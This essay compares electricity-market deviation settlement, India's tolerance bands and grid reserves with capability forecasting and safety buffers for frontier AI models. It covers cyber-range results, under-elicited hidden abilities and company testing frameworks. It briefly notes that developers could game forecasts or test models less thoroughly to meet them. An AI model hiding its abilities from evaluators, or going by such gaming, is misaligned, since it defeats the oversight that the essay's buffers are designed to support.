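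Suppose the day-ahead price is $50, the price for surplus is $40 and the price for shortfall is $80. The owner is considering raising its offer by one megawatt-hour. If output exceeds the offer, the owner sells that megawatt-hour for $50 instead of $40 and gains $10. If output falls short, the owner sells it for $50, must buy it back for $80 and loses $30.

Let *F* be the probability that output falls short of the offer. The extra megawatt-hour is worth offering as long as the expected gain, (1 − *F*) × $10, exceeds the expected loss, *F* × $30. *F* rises with the offer, and the expected gain and loss are equal when *F* is 0.25. The best offer is therefore the 25th percentile of the forecast.

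In general, with *D* for the day-ahead price, *S* for the surplus price and *B* for the shortfall price, the owner should raise the offer until

(1 − *F*) × (*D* − *S*) = *F* × (*B* − *D*)

which rearranges to

*F* = (*D* − *S*) / (*B* − *S*)

With the prices above, this is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. Pinson derives the same rule and identifies it as a version of the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. A wind farm owner who pays heavily for shortfalls offers less energy for the same reason that a newsvendor who loses little on unsold papers buys more of them.

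The rule assumes that the owner wants the highest average revenue and is too small to affect prices. The owner must also forecast the deviation prices the day before, because they depend on whether the whole system turns out to have too much power or too little. The $40 and $80 are therefore best understood as the owner's expected averages.

The deviation charges in this example are proportional to pinball loss. Compared with selling everything at the day-ahead price, a surplus of 20 megawatt-hours costs the owner 20 × $10 = $200, and a shortfall of 20 costs 20 × $30 = $600. These are 40 times the pinball losses of 5 and 15 calculated earlier, and 40 is the gap in dollars between the two deviation prices. Two-price settlement therefore works as a scoring rule whose penalties are paid in money. The owner earns the most by offering a true quantile of its forecast, and an outsider who knows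 the expected prices can work out which quantile it is.

That makes the offer informative, but not a prediction of output. Anyone who took the offer of 80 as the owner's best guess would underestimate output, since the owner expects to exceed 80 three times out of four. The offer would equal the median only if surpluses and shortfalls were equally costly, for example at prices of $40 and $60.

### What changes with a single price

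Most European markets have moved to a single price for deviations in the past few years. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, show that the owner's best strategy then changes completely. Revenue follows the formula from the first section, with *Q* for the scheduled quantity, *q* for the delivered quantity and *R* for the price of deviations. Rearranging it puts the schedule in one place:

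revenue = *R* × *q* + (*D* − *R*) × *Q*

The first part doesn't depend on what the owner promised. The second part is a straight line in *Q*, so its highest point is always at one end. Whatever the wind forecast, an owner who expects the day-ahead price to be above the deviation price should promise the farm's full capacity, and one who expects the opposite should promise nothing.

The table compares the two systems for a farm that can produce up to 200 megawatt-hours in an hour. Its output is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 140, the day-ahead price is $50, and the deviation price doesn't depend on the farm's output.

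| Offer | Two prices ($40 and $80) | One price, expected to be $45 | One price, expected to be $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | $4,000 | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| 60 MWh | $4,600 | $4,800 | $5,400 |
| 80 MWh | $4,700 | $4,900 | $5,200 |
| 100 MWh | $4,600 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 140 MWh | $3,800 | $5,200 | $4,600 |
| 200 MWh | $2,000 | $5,500 | $4,000 |

With two prices, the owner's expected revenue is highest if it promises 80 megawatt-hours, the 25th percentile of its forecast. With one price, expected to be $45, the owner can expect to earn $500 more by promising 200 megawatt-hours than by promising the 100 it expects to deliver, even though it knows the farm can't produce more than 140 in that hour.

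Bruninx and colleagues tested such strategies with data from the Belgian market and a North Sea wind farm for the first half of 2024. They assumed that the owner knew the day-ahead and balancing prices in advance, so their results are an upper limit on profit. Bigger gambles earned more when they left the historical prices unchanged. But when they recalculated the prices to include the effect of the farm's own deviations, the all-or-nothing strategy lost money over the long run, even with perfect knowledge of the historical prices.

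The farm's size explains the loss. Belgian offshore farms have capacities above 100 megawatts, while Belgium's total system imbalance stayed within 100 megawatts in either direction almost 58% of the time. A farm that deviates by its full capacity can therefore turn a national shortage into a surplus, and its owner then receives a poor price for the deviation it meant to profit from. A small onshore farm affects prices too little to be deterred in this way.

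Bruninx and colleagues propose that owners limit the gamble by capping the average squared deviation. The best offer is the expected output plus or minus a margin, which is the square root of the difference between the cap and the forecast's variance. The farm in the table has an expected output of 100 megawatt-hours and a variance of about 533. With a cap of 900, the margin is √(900 − 533) ≈ 19 megawatt-hours, so the owner would offer either 119 or 81. In the Belgian test, a modest allowance of this kind still earned more than offering the forecast itself, so an owner who limits the risk sensibly still has a reason to misstate what it expects.

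Large producers may also learn how their offers move prices. In *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer*, Singhal, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) simulated the German market, which also has a single deviation price. Their bidding program used past revenue and information available before each auction to improve its offers, and earned more than the other strategies they compared it with.

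The settlement rule therefore strongly affects whether a declaration is honest. PJM's single price for deviations doesn't give wind farms an incentive to declare honestly, but PJM requires some of them to offer at least their forecast. Someone has to check the forecasts to enforce such a rule. A tolerance band such as India's also changes the incentive, because deviations inside the band cost little or nothing.

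A scheme for AI developers could easily repeat the single-price problem. If a regulator charged a developer for each point a model's capability score came in above the developer's forecast, and paid it the same amount for each point below, the developer would do best by forecasting the highest score the rules allowed, whatever it expected. The regulator would learn very little about the model's likely capabilities.

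Farm owners and AI developers also differ in how much they control the result. Bruninx and colleagues assume a farm can't change its output. They note that if an owner could freely cut production, a surplus would carry less risk than a shortfall, because the owner could discard the excess. A developer can hold back a product, but it can't discard an ability that an internal model already has. It might also be tempted to meet a forecast by testing the model less thoroughly.

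### The recent record of AI forecasts

Even an honest developer needs a forecast reliable enough to base a promise on. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

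His own worst forecasting errors were about benchmarks. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median was almost exact for FrontierMath and close for two tests of software and research engineering, but far too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

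| Measure | Forecast | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench | 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
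| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The 32% and 23% are Todd's own forecasts, the task-length figure is what most forecasters expected, and the revenue figure comes from superforecasters. Todd's own task-length forecast of about six hours was better than most and seemed on track in October. For three of his formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and the two that missed were much too low.

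He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally hard. He now thinks that at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

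The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, according to Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

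Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress toward superhuman AI and included many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded those predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged, because the headline figure combines categories of prediction, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. A settlement rule would have to fix the averaging method before the results came in, or a developer and its critics could each pick the average they preferred.

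Forecasts that underestimate AI progress matter more for safety than those that overestimate it, because they can leave safeguards unfinished when an ability arrives. Asking more forecasters doesn't help much when superforecasters, experts and the public all miss in the same direction, because their errors don't cancel out.

### Predicting capability from compute

A developer knows more about its next model than outside forecasters do, much as a wind farm owner knows the state of its own turbines. The developer can also train small models before a large one. Researchers fit equations called scaling laws to such runs to relate training compute and data to the model's pretraining loss.

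Loss is the easy part to forecast, but even a perfect prediction of it would have missed everything that later training added to OpenAI's o3. Extrapolating loss can also fail. In early 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling about seven times as fast as before. Extending the old trend for six months would have predicted a fall of 0.011, but at the new pace it fell by about 0.078.

Forecasts of benchmark scores also have to account for how much effort testers put into eliciting the model's abilities. Apollo Research made two forecasts for the same software engineering problems, assuming different levels of elicitation, and they were 33 percentage points apart. A developer who published only one of these figures, without specifying the tools and prompts, could claim success over a very wide range of results. Compute is therefore most useful for forecasting loss, which is among the quantities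 least closely connected with harm.

### A sudden jump in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, so a company that had timed its defences to the trend would have been late by about that much. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

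The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger network security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 successes in 12 runs. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

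The specialists who designed the test hadn't expected this. They had watched the previous jump only months earlier, yet thought the range would hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Other tests of the same generation of models showed a large but less abrupt improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates hacking abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

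Part of the difference probably comes from how the tests count success. A model finishes an attack only if it gets through every step. If an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one independently 90% of the time, it will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. Real attacks are less simple, since a model can retry a failed step or find another route, but the example shows how a modest improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the overall success rate.

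The April results fit this pattern. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose from 16 to 22, while complete attacks rose from none to three in ten. A developer would probably find the number of steps easier to forecast. But the harm comes from complete attacks, so a forecast that the model will get two-thirds of the way through is less reassuring than it sounds.

### How many results it takes to judge a forecaster

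A producer in a market that settles every 15 minutes gets 35,040 results a year. Neighbouring periods share the same weather, and Pinson cautions that this correlation reduces the information in a sample. But even if an auditor counted each day as one result, a year would give 365. If an owner's 90% ranges covered the outcome only 75% of the time, a year of daily results would clearly show it, because the gap of 15 percentage points is much larger than the margin of sampling error, which would be about 4 or 5 points.

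An AI developer releases a few major models a year. Suppose it has published 90% ranges for ten of them, and its ranges also really cover the outcome only 75% of the time. The chance that at least nine of the ten results fall inside is

10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.188 + 0.056 ≈ 0.24

An auditor who set the pass mark at nine out of ten would wrongly pass an overconfident developer about 24% of the time. The auditor would also fail, about 26% of the time, a developer whose 90% ranges really do cover 90% of outcomes.

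Cutting both errors to around 5% would take about 65 independent forecasts, or 16 years at four major releases a year. The developer could publish several forecasts for each model, covering mathematics, hacking and biology, but they would tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that is stronger than expected in one area is often stronger in others. Pooling the results of a dozen companies would provide enough forecasts sooner, but it would show only whether the industry was overconfident, not which companies were. The companies' errors would also be related, as the widespread underestimates of the past 18 months suggest.

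By the time a developer had made 65 forecasts, its systems would have changed so much that the early forecasts might be weak evidence of its forecasting skill. Wind forecasters improve their methods too, but the physics of wind stays the same.

A single large miss can still reveal a bad forecast. If a developer gives a 90% range of 30% to 50% and the model scores 94%, something was wrong with the forecast. It is much harder to detect from a small sample that a developer is slightly too confident every time. Small samples also weaken the financial incentive that works for wind farms, because the quantile rule pays off on average over thousands of hours, and a company that makes four forecasts a year makes too few to rely on that average.

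### Stating expected capability before training

The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already encourages capability forecasts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* draws mainly on the code to show what a company's policy might look like. In the example, the company defines tiers of capability for each major risk and estimates when it may reach the higher ones.

One of METR's sample tiers is specific enough to forecast. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Under the draft, the company would also run lighter tests during development, for instance after each doubling of effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods). These results would let the company notice that its estimate was going wrong before it finished the model, much as a wind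 farm owner can by watching the weather through the day.

A date estimate is weaker than a day-ahead schedule in that a company could write "between one and five years" and be right almost whatever happened. An auditor would need a probability for the range to score the estimate, and the company would also need some reason to make the range narrow.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes something closer to a schedule. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they do it. Belfield suggests that before each major training run, each company share the expected dates, the amount of compute, a description of the data and the capability level it expects, including whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. After training, others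 could compare the results with the company's forecast.

Belfield sees this partly as a way to give people notice. Testers could reserve staff for the weeks when a model will be ready, and governments could prepare their cyber defences. It would also allow a consistency check. Under scaling laws, the dates, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, so people could question any figures that didn't fit together. That check is less reliable than when he wrote, because compute has become a poorer guide to capability. An outsider who saw a small training run next to an ambitious capability forecast couldn't tell whether the developer had made a mistake or was using a better training method.

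Companies may object to the work involved and to the loss of commercial secrecy. Belfield thinks the work is small, because a company planning such an expensive project already has these figures. Secrecy is a concern because training dates and compute reveal costs and likely release dates to competitors, who might change their own plans in response. He suggests giving sensitive details only to governments or other trusted bodies and publishing the rest. Electricity markets have a similar conflict between disclosure and secrecy. A confidential declaration can still bind the company that makes it if somebody trustworthy holds a dated copy.

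Belfield accepts that even the best efforts won't predict capabilities perfectly, and he wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises during training. This is sensible given the record above, because a forecast made before training might be wrong by a year or more. A company shouldn't rely on it alone to decide when its safeguards need to be ready.

OpenAI voluntarily made a declaration of this type before it released Astra. It said the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls to match.

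The announcement warned outsiders and described what the company was doing in response. But OpenAI already had a model to test when it made the announcement, so it is closer to a late revision of a schedule than to a promise made the day before. It also can't be scored, because "cannot rule out" would have been just as true if the model had turned out to be well below the threshold. If OpenAI had stated a 70% chance of reaching Critical and specified the tests that would decide it, anyone could have recorded the result and compared it with the company's next forecast.

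## Setting a tolerance band and tightening it

Even a good forecaster rarely matches the schedule exactly, so every market needs a rule for small deviations. American markets settle every deviation, however small. India gives wind and solar plants a tolerance band and penalises them only for deviations outside it.

India's Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC) narrowed the band in April 2026 and plans to keep tightening it until 2031. In their comments on the plan, forty-six producers, power buyers, public bodies and researchers argued about how wide the band should be, what to measure deviations against, how fast to tighten and which plants to exempt. Anyone who sets a tolerance for AI forecasts will face much the same argument.

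### India's band and the formula behind it

CERC's *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation* (2026) sets out the rules and the timetable. On 1 April 2026 the band narrowed from ±10% to ±5% for solar plants and solar-wind hybrids, and from ±15% to ±10% for wind plants, whose output is harder to predict. A second tier covers the five percentage points beyond each band.

Until March 2026, CERC calculated these percentages by dividing a plant's deviation by its available capacity, which is roughly what its working equipment could produce in ideal weather. Conventional plants had a harder test, because CERC divided their deviations by scheduled output. The new formula for wind and solar mixes the two, using a weight called X:

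deviation (%) = 100 × (actual output − scheduled output) / [X% of available capacity + (100 − X)% of scheduled output]

(One commenter pointed out that the official version mixes megawatt-hours with megawatts.)

Suppose a plant with 100 megawatts of available capacity schedules 40 and delivers 48. When X is 100%, the error is divided by capacity alone, so the deviation is 8/100 = 8%. When X is 0%, the same error is divided by the schedule alone, so the deviation is 8/40 = 20%.

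X will fall to zero by April 2031, but until then it will fall more slowly for wind than for solar. JSA's *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission sets trajectory for deviation computation in renewable energy* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, attributes the difference to wind being more variable. The table applies both paths to the plant in the example.

| Year starting 1 April | X for solar and hybrid | Deviation | X for wind | Deviation |
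|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 8.0% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 2027 | 90% | 8.5% | 95% | 8.2% |
| 2028 | 75% | 9.4% | 85% | 8.8% |
| 2029 | 55% | 11.0% | 65% | 10.1% |
| 2030 | 30% | 13.8% | 35% | 13.1% |
| 2031 onwards | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% |

A solar plant with this error was inside the band until March 2026, is now in the second tier, and will be beyond that tier from April 2029. A wind plant with the same error pays no penalty until March 2029. For a schedule of 40 megawatts, the largest penalty-free error for a solar plant was 10 megawatts under the old rules, is 5 now, and will be 2 from 2031. The last reduction comes entirely from the change in denominator, since the band stays at ±5%.

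The denominator matters most when a plant schedules little power. If a 100-megawatt solar plant schedules 2 megawatts at dawn and delivers 3, its deviation is 1% of its capacity but 50% of its schedule. The power committee for southern India suggested keeping X at 5% permanently, which would reduce the 50% deviation to about 14%. CERC stayed with zero and told the national grid control centre to devise a procedure for periods with very small schedules.

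### Who pays for a narrower band

Grid-India, which operates the national grid, simulated the new rules on 16 solar, wind and hybrid plants. The simulation covered 41 weeks, from September 2024 to June 2025, according to *CERC's Proposal on Deviation Settlement for Wind & Solar Sellers* (2025). Solar plants stayed within the old band 74–84% of the time and within the new one 45–58% of the time, as Power Peak Digest's *CERC proposes phased shift in deviation settlement for wind and solar generators* (2025) reports. The range for wind plants fell from 73–93% to 32–73%. A solar plant that changed nothing would therefore miss the band about half the time, up from about a fifth.

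Construction World's *CERC Proposes Stricter Grid Deviation Rules for Renewable Projects* reports that Grid-India also estimated revenue losses of 3.5% to 11.1% for solar plants, 2.4% to 11.8% for hybrids and as much as 48.2% for wind.

Producers criticized the simulation for being small and short. The Indian Wind Power Association added that Grid-India had deliberately picked some plants with poor forecasts and some with very good ones, so the results didn't show what an average plant would lose. It also complained that the simulated plants never changed their behaviour. This probably overstates the losses, since a plant that pays more for its errors has a reason to buy better forecasts.

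The solar industry's national federation said producers had budgeted for deviation losses of 0.75% of revenue on solar and hybrid plants and 1.5% on wind. It calculated that if losses instead reached 11% and 48%, annual returns of 14% to 15% would drop by about 5.5 and 24 percentage points, and some would turn negative. Crisil, a credit ratings agency, expects a drop of only 0.5 to 1 percentage point for projects that don't manage their deviations, according to Business Standard's *Stricter DSM rules may cut renewable project IRRs by up to 100 bps* (2026). The federation used the worst simulated losses, which may explain most of the difference.

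Distribution companies, which buy the power and sell it to homes and businesses, wanted CERC to move faster. Tamil Nadu's company argued that lenient rules leave too little money in the fund that pays for balancing the grid, so distributors and then consumers have to cover the rest. It added that the state's regulator had been measuring deviations against schedules since April 2024. Uttar Pradesh's company wanted X at zero by 2028, and Karnataka's transmission company wanted to skip the gradual path and switch in April 2027.

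Prayas Energy Group, a non-profit research organisation, provided the largest body of evidence. It analysed two years of 15-minute records covering more than 70% of the solar and wind capacity connected to interstate lines in western and southern India. It recommended cutting X first to 40–50% for solar and 60–70% for wind, then to zero from the 2027–28 financial year.

CERC cited the Prayas study to defend Grid-India's smaller one, but chose to tighten more slowly than Prayas had recommended. It also chose a slower pace than in its own proposal of September 2025, which would have cut X by 20 points a year for both wind and solar. CERC's main reason for tightening was the growth of renewable power, which reached 51.5% of India's generation mix on one day in July 2025. When wind and solar were a small part of the supply, their errors hardly mattered to the grid. CERC also noted that producers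 had been required to forecast since 2015.

CERC is right that the denominator matters, but one piece of its evidence is weaker than it seems. Karnataka's grid operator reported that the state's wind output missed its schedule by more than 250 megawatts over 60% of the time. CERC compared this with a figure of about 26% "relative to" available capacity, but a 250-megawatt miss is the same size whatever the denominator.

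### The court cases and the next draft

Three groups of producers have challenged the 2024 regulations behind the new band in the Delhi High Court. The court barred "coercive steps" against them while the cases continue. CERC read this as leaving it free to make rules and issued the order on X. But it made enforcement subject to the outcome of the cases and accepted that nobody could take coercive action under the order while the court's interim protection lasted. The tighter band is therefore in force, but the authorities can't compel everyone to pay for going outside it.

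The Delhi High Court's *Indian Wind Power Association & Ors vs Union Of India* (2026) describes a related dispute over the 2022 version of the rules. In April 2026 the grid operator in Andhra Pradesh told two wind producers to pay their overdue deviation charges before it would process their applications to use the grid in May. It then approved them for seven days, citing "persistent over-scheduling and significant under-injection", and from June it approved only part of their capacity, a week at a time. The producers went back to court and argued that withholding access was itself coercion.

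CERC's *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) (Third Amendment)*, proposed in May 2026, would go further by charging new wind and solar plants for deviations on the same terms as other sellers. The change would cover projects with bid dates from 1 January 2027, and projects outside the bidding system that start operating from 1 January 2029. Existing plants would stay under the current rules, according to Power Line's *Revising the Rules*.

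The renewable energy ministry objected that weather-dependent plants shouldn't face the same terms as coal or hydro plants. It warned that investors would find the projects riskier and that companies would raise their prices (Ojha, 2026, *India's MNRE pushes for separate DSM rules for PV and wind projects*). Prayas wanted CERC to clarify which tolerance band the new plants would get and to set a path for bringing existing plants into line. The draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but Ojha still described it as a proposal on 2 July, and Business Standard's 1 October report on the tightened rules doesn't mention the draft.

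### Choosing a band for AI forecasts

India's ±5% and ±10% bands are round numbers. A regulator could instead derive the width from past errors, by deciding how often a competent forecaster should stay inside the band. India's wind energy association proposed a version of this, in which a six-month pilot would measure how much forecasting had improved. The band would be ±5% if forecasting improved by more than 10%, ±12% if it improved by 5% to 10%, and ±15% if it improved by less. This would reward producers who made no effort with a wider band.

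Past forecasts of AI progress give little guidance on how wide the band should be. A band of ±5 points would easily have covered the error in the median FrontierMath forecast for 2025, but Todd's forecast for 2026 was already 62 points too low by September. Almost any forecast would fall within a band wide enough for both years.

The choice of denominator would be as contentious for AI as it is in India. Suppose a developer's latest model scores 176 on a capability index. The developer forecasts 180 for the next model, which then scores 184. The error is about 2% of the forecast score but 100% of the forecast improvement. A company would naturally prefer to publish the 2%, but that figure means very little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The forecast improvement is a better denominator, but when it is close to zero, as scheduled solar output is at dawn, even a small error becomes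 a huge percentage.

Dividing by the forecast also lets a plant widen its own band by forecasting more output. At X = 0, a solar plant that schedules 40 megawatts may miss by 2 without penalty, and one that schedules 60 may miss by 3. Singh's *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation*, a response to CERC from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, suggests dividing instead by the plant's actual output, smoothed over three or five 15-minute periods and then averaged over the previous two or three days. Singh's purpose is to even out the variability of wind and sunshine, but the change would also make the band hard to widen, because a plant would find it hard to inflate its metered output. For an AI developer, the equivalent denominator would be the average improvement between its last few models.

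Singh also proposes insurance against deviation charges and would excuse large deviations near the path of a cyclone. That exemption makes sense for a wind farm because everyone can see the cyclone. An equivalent for AI would excuse a developer whose model made a sudden, unforeseen jump in ability, which is the deviation outsiders most need to know about.

CERC tightens the band slowly at first, cutting X for solar by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points in successive years, which gives plants time to adapt before the largest cuts. A fixed timetable helps companies plan, but it relies on their forecasts improving by the end of it. One Indian producer complained that CERC was demanding far more accuracy from the same weather-forecasting infrastructure as three years earlier. The objection would be stronger for AI, where forecasts got worse in 2026 as progress sped up. A regulator that had committed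 in 2025 to narrowing the band each year would have been narrowing it while errors grew.

Existing projects cause most of the legal trouble in India. Their owners bid for long fixed-price contracts under the old rules, and several want compensation for the change. AI developers would have a weaker case for compensation, because they replace their models every few months and could apply a new rule to the next one. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since people can keep using them for years and the developer can't recall them.

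### Pooling errors

Wind and solar plants can reduce their deviations by sharing a schedule. If one plant delivers 8 megawatts too much and its neighbour 7 too little, their combined error is 1 megawatt. Indian rules allow plants connected to the same pooling station, where their power enters the grid, to settle as a group through a coordinating agency. Prayas found that this could cut penalties by 30% to 65%, although the benefit shrinks quickly once X falls below 60%. Many plants have not yet formed pools, which CERC gave as one reason for making the early cuts in X small.

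How much a pool helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. For *n* plants of equal size with equally uncertain output, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

typical error of the pool, in percent = typical error of one plant, in percent × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*]

Pooling four plants with unrelated errors halves their percentage error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, pooling four plants reduces it by only 16%, and pooling even a thousand would reduce it by less than 23%. The producer Continuum objected that plants at one station often share the same wind and sun, so their errors don't cancel.

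AI developers' errors are probably closer to the second case, since most forecasters have recently missed in the same direction. Pooling also has a more basic limitation for AI. On the grid, only the total has to be right, so a surplus at one plant makes up for a shortfall at another, but a model that turns out weaker than expected doesn't offset the danger from one that turns out stronger. A limit on dangerous abilities therefore has to apply to each model separately.

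### Buffers below a dangerous capability

A tolerance band extends to both sides of the promised value, and errors within it aren't penalized, whereas a safety buffer lies entirely below a limit. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can score 70% on a hacking test. If that limit had a tolerance of ±5 points, a developer could reach 75% without penalty, so the real limit would be 75%. With a 15-point buffer, the developer would have to act at 55%.

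A regulator therefore tightens a band by narrowing it but tightens a buffer by widening it. The margin also burdens different people in each case. When an Indian solar plant misses its schedule but stays inside the band, distributors and consumers pay to balance the grid. When an AI developer holds back a model that has entered the buffer but would have been harmless, the developer and its customers bear the loss.

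CERC has also considered a one-sided rule. India's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. In September 2025 CERC proposed paying existing wind and solar plants nothing for surplus output whenever the frequency was at or above 50.05 hertz. Producers replied that a shortfall at such times helps the grid, so they shouldn't have to pay for one. Prayas calculated that the frequency was that high about 9.5% of the time, but that the rule would have affected less than 1% of generation. The proposal doesn't appear in the May 2026 draft.

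Early AI safety frameworks specified numerical buffers. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so if it expected a dangerous ability to emerge at 600 units of effective compute, the warning tests should trip at 100.

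The buffer has to be larger than the testing interval. In the worst case, a model tested at 99 units is just below the warning level, and the next test comes at 396. That test triggers the warning, and training could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching the danger point of 600, which leaves some room to continue while staff analyse the results. With a buffer of only three, the warning level would be 200, so a model could pass a test at 199 and reach 796, well beyond the danger point, before anyone tested it again.

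Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

Companies have since moved away from most of these numbers. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic kept the factor of four, lengthened the interval to six months, and asked staff to estimate how much test results might improve before the next full round. The version it adopted in February 2026 relies more on risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind now promises to test its most powerful models regularly, without a fixed multiple. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets threshold scores on automated tests, and a model that reaches one gets closer study because it may have crossed a capability threshold.

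The fixed multiples had a weakness, since compute has become a poor guide to ability, but they were easy to check. An outsider with the training records could have seen whether Anthropic tested at four times the compute or at five, whereas almost any schedule would satisfy a promise to test "regularly".

Early-warning levels have lasted better than the intervals. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

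The EU's code of practice also calls for safety margins to cover improvements after the test, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and users getting around the safeguards. A developer could size a buffer by estimating the first two and adding an allowance for statistical error. If it expects up to 8 points of improvement before the next test, 10 points of hidden ability and 5 points of statistical error, the warning level for a danger level of 70% would be 70 − 8 − 10 − 5 = 47%. The allowance for hidden ability can easily be the largest, given the 33-point gap between Apollo Research's two forecasts, so a developer that puts little effort into testing would need a very large buffer. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to test well, because better testing would justify a smaller buffer.

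A buffer of this kind fails if the score jumps over it, as the rate of completed attacks did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. The number of steps completed is a better trigger. On the institute's earlier 32-step range, Claude Opus 4.6 would have set off a warning at 12 steps, before Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack.

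## Holding reserves for promises that are missed

A producer that sells 100 megawatt-hours and delivers 90 will owe money, but its customers still have power because another plant supplies the missing ten before the bill is worked out. System operators such as PJM expect some producers to miss their schedules every day, so they pay other plants to stand by and can order plants to produce more or less.

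Supply and demand have to match from second to second. When supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and automatic controls at some plants raise output. This response stops the fall, and in continental Europe it must be complete within 30 seconds. Slower reserves bring the frequency back to 50 hertz over the following minutes, and other plants then take over so that the fast reserves are free for the next failure. The operator can do all this before it knows which producer fell short.

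### How much reserve to hold

Reserves cost money because a plant on standby can't sell the same capacity as energy, so the operator has to decide how rare a shortfall to cover. It looks at forecast errors in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output.

Suppose a region's demand forecast for tomorrow has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 600 megawatts, and its wind and solar forecast has one of 800. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error in net load is √(600² + 800²) = 1,000 megawatts. If the errors also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the operator needs these reserves against a shortage:

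| Percentile of error covered | Reserve needed | Hours a year when the error is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 670 MW | 2,190 |
| 97.5th | 1,960 MW | 219 |
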